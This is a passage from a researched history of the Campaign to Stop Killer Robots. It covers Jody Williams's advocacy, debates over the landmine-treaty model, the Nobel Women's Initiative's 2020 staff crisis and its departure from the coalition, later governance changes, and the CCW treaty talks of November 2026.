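Williams was still one of the campaign's main public speakers five years later. Nearly a hundred campaigners met in Berlin from 21 to 23 March 2019, and the participant list in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) shows her as the Initiative's only participant, as in London. She spoke at a press conference with Sharkey and Wareham, at a public event for about 200 people, and on a panel about the diplomatic routes to a ban treaty.

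The campaign had chosen Berlin partly to press the German government. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018 to work for a ban, but the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, was pursuing a non-binding declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed a treaty. "You cannot lead from the rear," Williams told reporters. Reuters also reported that she and other activists had warned that fully autonomous weapons could be in use within three or four years. Most of the estimates the campaign gave at its launch had been much longer. In October 2019 she took part in a campaign press conference at the United Nations in New York.

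These appearances brought coverage, but there is little sign they changed what the most powerful governments would accept. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2019, most of the 43 states that spoke wanted the expert talks to continue until a review conference at the end of 2021, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). The subject had been on the CCW's agenda for six years, and states had still not begun negotiating a treaty.

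A later appeal about landmines suggests that the difficulty was not limited to robots. In June 2025, a hundred Nobel laureates asked Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to stay in the Mine Ban Treaty, according to the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Nobel Laureates Back the Ban on Antipersonnel Landmines* (2025). All five left. A laureate can draw news coverage to a subject and speak to diplomats directly, but this has less influence once a government believes its security is at stake.

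### How well the landmine model fitted

According to Wareham's record of the 2013 London conference, Brian Wood of Amnesty asked fellow campaigners to be careful with comparisons to landmines. Mines are simple to produce, and dozens of countries had made them. Wood named only five countries that were developing robotic weapons: the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea. A treaty without these five would have left out the governments whose plans most worried the campaign, so he thought a process outside the UN could be very difficult. He wanted to persuade these governments that a ban was the safest course for them too, since others could hack or steal the technology and use it against them.

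In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer criticised the legal argument that the campaign had borrowed from landmine campaigners. The principle of distinction had worked well against landmines, because a mine cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. But they point out that condemning autonomous weapons on this ground implies that the weapons become acceptable once they can make the distinction. They would make human dignity the main argument instead. Their criticism applies more to *Losing Humanity* than to Williams's moral objection. Sauer had a connection to the campaign, having attended the Berlin meeting with ICRAC.

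Autonomy is also harder to ban than a mine because it is a function, not a type of object. Software can add it to many kinds of weapon, and the same drone might choose its own target on one flight and wait for an operator's order on the next. A treaty can address this by requiring human control over attacks instead of listing forbidden machines. The campaign moved in that direction in November 2019, when it proposed a treaty that would combine prohibitions with positive obligations. Docherty (2020) explained and defended the proposal in *FAQ Treaty Elements*.

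The campaign's choice of forum was a separate problem, because the CCW decides by consensus, which Wareham herself called its "fundamental weakness" in her message for the campaign's 2018 report. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that landmine campaigners left the CCW after one unsuccessful review conference, whereas the campaign against killer robots stayed for two review cycles. If anything, it had followed the landmine model too little on this point. But leaving was also harder for it, because by 2019 no government of similar standing had offered to lead negotiations on autonomous weapons, as Canada had for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Thirty states supported a ban that year, by the campaign's count.

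Campaigners replied that the earlier treaties were still useful precedents. Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed out that the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a victim sets off but allows those that a human operator detonates, so states had already banned one weapon because nobody controls when it explodes or whom it kills. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, concedes that no single treaty is a complete model, but argues that drafters should adapt what exists instead of starting from nothing. This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are too new for a treaty. It doesn't address Wood's concern, because a precedent can help states draft a ban but gives the countries developing the weapons no new reason to join it.

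## The Nobel Women's Initiative's departure in 2020 and the coalition's governance since

In July 2020, nine months after Williams's press conference at the United Nations, five employees and two core consultants of the Nobel Women's Initiative resigned together. They wrote that the organisation needed "profound organizational reforms" and had to "uproot embedded patriarchal practices" to live up to its own values. They said they had raised concerns and proposed solutions at every level of the leadership before resigning. They accused the leadership of failing to address these concerns openly and of trying to "devalue and diminish our voices". *Nobel Women's Initiative leaders 'profoundly shaken' as seven staff step down* (Oppenheim, 2020) reports that they said they were speaking out to protect future staff and women activists.

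In August, 34 former employees, consultants and interns signed a letter supporting them. Many of the signatories had worried over the years about their own well-being or that of colleagues, and many felt they had no safe way to say so. Some who did speak up "faced repercussions". The signatories acknowledged that the Initiative had taken some action at the time, but thought it had not addressed the underlying problems in its structure and culture. Because they had already left, it is hard to attribute the resignations to a single quarrel. The excerpts that the Nobel Women's Initiative later published from both letters describe no specific incidents and accuse nobody by name.

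### The laureates' reply and the outside review

The Initiative's board, then made up of the laureates Williams, Ebadi, Menchú, Gbowee and Karman, said in a joint statement that they were "profoundly shaken and saddened" by the loss of the staff. They wrote that they had known of "organisational challenges" but regretted not recognising how deeply these had affected people. They ordered an external review and promised to overhaul the Initiative's leadership, governance and personnel practices.

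An outside organisation, Community Resource Exchange, carried out the review. It identified five themes:

- a toxic, top-down and patriarchal culture
- emotional, psychological and racially charged harm to staff
- constant insecurity about jobs and pay
- weak infrastructure
- inconsistent and conflicting values among the board and leadership

The reviewers made fifteen recommendations, the first being to "believe the women". Their findings support the main complaints of those who had resigned. The Initiative's public account lists the themes but not the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how widespread each problem was. But the Initiative commissioned the review itself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

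The Initiative accepted the findings and apologised. It said that its founders had copied the hierarchical structures they already knew, and that a gap had grown between the values of its public work and life inside the office. It also admitted that it had "failed to hear and appropriately respond to those who reached out". In their first statement, the laureates had regretted not seeing how serious the problem was, but had not said that they failed people who came to them.

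The laureates appointed an interim board with the power to make the organisation's decisions. The board's first priority was to make amends to the people the Initiative had harmed. The board was also to find new leaders, write new policies and design a form of governance that gave staff more power. The laureates promised to support the organisation and rethink their own role in it. The Initiative announced these plans fifteen years after its founding, or in about 2021. The announcement does not include their results.

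### Two withdrawals

The crisis soon affected the Initiative's work with Korea Peace Now!, a women's campaign to formally end the Korean War. The Initiative had been one of its four main partners. According to the campaign's *Statement on Nobel Women's Initiative*, most of those who resigned were women of colour, and several were consultants to the campaign. The Initiative withdrew from the Korean campaign because of the external review and the need to focus fully on its internal process. Liz Bernstein, the Initiative's co-executive director, also stepped down as the Korean campaign's co-coordinator.

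The Initiative left the Stop Killer Robots steering committee on 31 December 2020. The campaign's *Annual Report 2020* records that the Initiative "stepped down from the board" that month but gives no reason. Wareham did not mention the departure in her farewell essay the following March, nor did the Initiative in its account of the crisis.

The crisis is the most likely explanation for the Initiative's departure. The Initiative had already given up one coalition to focus on its own affairs, and Bernstein had also been its second representative on the killer robots committee. The committee's 2018 rules required members to participate actively, which would have been difficult for a small organisation that had just lost much of its staff.

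None of this proves that the resignations and the departure were linked. Five months passed between them, and Williams could perhaps have carried on alone, since she had been the Initiative's only participant in both London and Berlin. The campaign was also changing in ways unrelated to the Initiative. It set up a working group on intersectionality in May 2020, promised in June to examine racism within its own structures, and adopted a new statement of vision and values in November. The Initiative may have left as part of this wider reorganisation or because other committee members wanted it to go, and the words "stepped down" fit any of these explanations.

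### From Human Rights Watch to Article 36

Three months later, in March 2021, Wareham stepped down as coordinator. She said the pandemic had brought forward her long-planned return from the United States to New Zealand. Richard Moyes of Article 36 replaced her, and his organization took over coordination from Human Rights Watch, which stayed on the committee.

Moyes took over a larger staff than Wareham had started with, and the campaign wanted its staff to be more visible, an approach it called "one voice, many faces". Three managers took more direct charge of membership, government relations and media. The government relations post, based in Geneva, was created in September 2020. During 2021 the staff grew to eight and gained a research team, which later launched a public record of each state's position on a treaty. That October the campaign rebranded as Stop Killer Robots.

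Pugwash, another of the seven founders, left the committee in August 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* gives the date but no reason. The campaign's silence about why the Initiative left was therefore not unusual, and it is no sign of a dispute. Stop Killer Robots later still listed Pugwash as an ordinary member, so it had remained in the coalition.

The coalition kept growing, from 174 organisations in March 2021 to 232 in March 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022*, and to 301 at the end of 2025. The campaign had credited much of its earlier growth to small grants, but these shrank from about $425,000 in the year to March 2021 to about $232,000 in the year to March 2025, so they cannot explain most of the later growth. The campaign's own money came from very few sources, with foundations supplying 97 per cent of its income in 2020–21, most of it still from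 the anonymous donors in Geneva.

### A chair, a director and a legal existence

Moyes stepped down in January 2024, and the committee's members took over coordinating the staff, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023*. This arrangement lasted about a year, until Nicole van Rooijen became executive director in January 2025. The campaign's earlier annual reports do not mention this post. Van Rooijen had worked for more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, most recently as head of protection for Asia and the Pacific, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director*.

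The committee also gained a chair, which it had not wanted in 2018, and a vice-chair. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024*, which covers the year to March 2025, lists Maria Pia Devoto as chair and Peter Asaro of ICRAC as vice-chair.

The campaign had no legal status of its own in 2018. It registered an association in Switzerland in 2023, but the association had no money or staff until August 2025, when it began work and took over the finances and personnel that Mines Action Canada had managed as fiscal sponsor. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* shows about 1.2 million Swiss francs in donations and grants by the end of December. Most of the year's funding still came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, although the campaign had made finding more donors its priority for 2025.

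These changes altered the balance of power in the coalition. Wareham and Moyes each ran the campaign's daily work while belonging to an organisation with a seat on the committee. Van Rooijen works for the campaign itself, so the person in charge no longer comes from a member organisation. The committee still decides on strategy, membership and small grants. Stop Killer Robots offers its current terms of reference on request, and its public pages do not show whether the 2018 rules on voting and silent consent still apply.

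Since 2025 the campaign has also addressed AI systems that help soldiers choose targets, including systems that leave the final decision to a person. Van Rooijen described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects people's personal data without consent and can end with a weapon attacking them. A treaty on autonomous weapons remains the campaign's main goal.

### Who sits on the committee now

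Two launch members, WILPF and the Association for Aid and Relief Japan, left the committee in 2024. The Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, a Nigerian youth group, and Protection, a disarmament organisation based in Egypt and France, joined the same year. With them, the committee gained the members from Africa and the Middle East that it had said it wanted in 2018.

The committee then had nine members. Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, a web page from July 2025, gives the number as ten but names the same nine as the 2025 annual report. By October 2026 three more had joined, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* listed twelve:

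| Organisation | Joined the committee | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, PAX | October 2012 | Still members |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | October 2012 | 31 December 2020 |
| Pugwash | October 2012 | August 2021 |
| Association for Aid and Relief Japan, WILPF | By April 2013 | 2024 |
| Amnesty International, SEHLAC | By October 2018 | Still members |
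| Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, Protection | 2024 | Still members |
| Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International, Soka Gakkai International | By October 2026 | Still members |

Five of the nine launch members therefore remain, all of them among the seven founders. Privacy International, which investigates government surveillance, suits the campaign's new interest in personal data. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, had already worked with the campaign for years, and in 2020 they co-hosted a forum on race in humanitarian disarmament. The committee now has twelve members, the most it wanted in 2018, so if that limit still holds, a new organisation can join only when another leaves.

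After the Initiative and WILPF left, the committee had no women's peace organisation. But women hold the two most senior posts. Van Rooijen is executive director, and the latest annual report to name a chair still lists Devoto.

Williams kept working with the campaign after the Initiative left the committee. In April 2024 she was one of 38 speakers at a campaign forum in Vienna, held alongside an Austrian government conference on autonomous weapons that 144 states attended. The campaign's report for that year describes her as a Nobel laureate and does not mention the Initiative. The report for 2025 mentions neither. The Initiative still takes part in disarmament debates, but its June 2025 appeal concerned landmines. It is unclear whether the Initiative remains an ordinary member of the coalition.

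### The treaty talks in November 2026

States have still not begun to negotiate the treaty the coalition wants, although most support one. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. The UN Secretary-General had asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, but in March the chair of the CCW talks expected them to miss that deadline, ThePrint reported. Their best chance to start was the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. A clear majority there backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus,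 an instrument", and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The United States and Israel had also opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding. The CCW's 128 member countries will continue talks until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Van Rooijen warned that the delay endangers civilians because armies are already using such technology. Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW, as happened with landmines.
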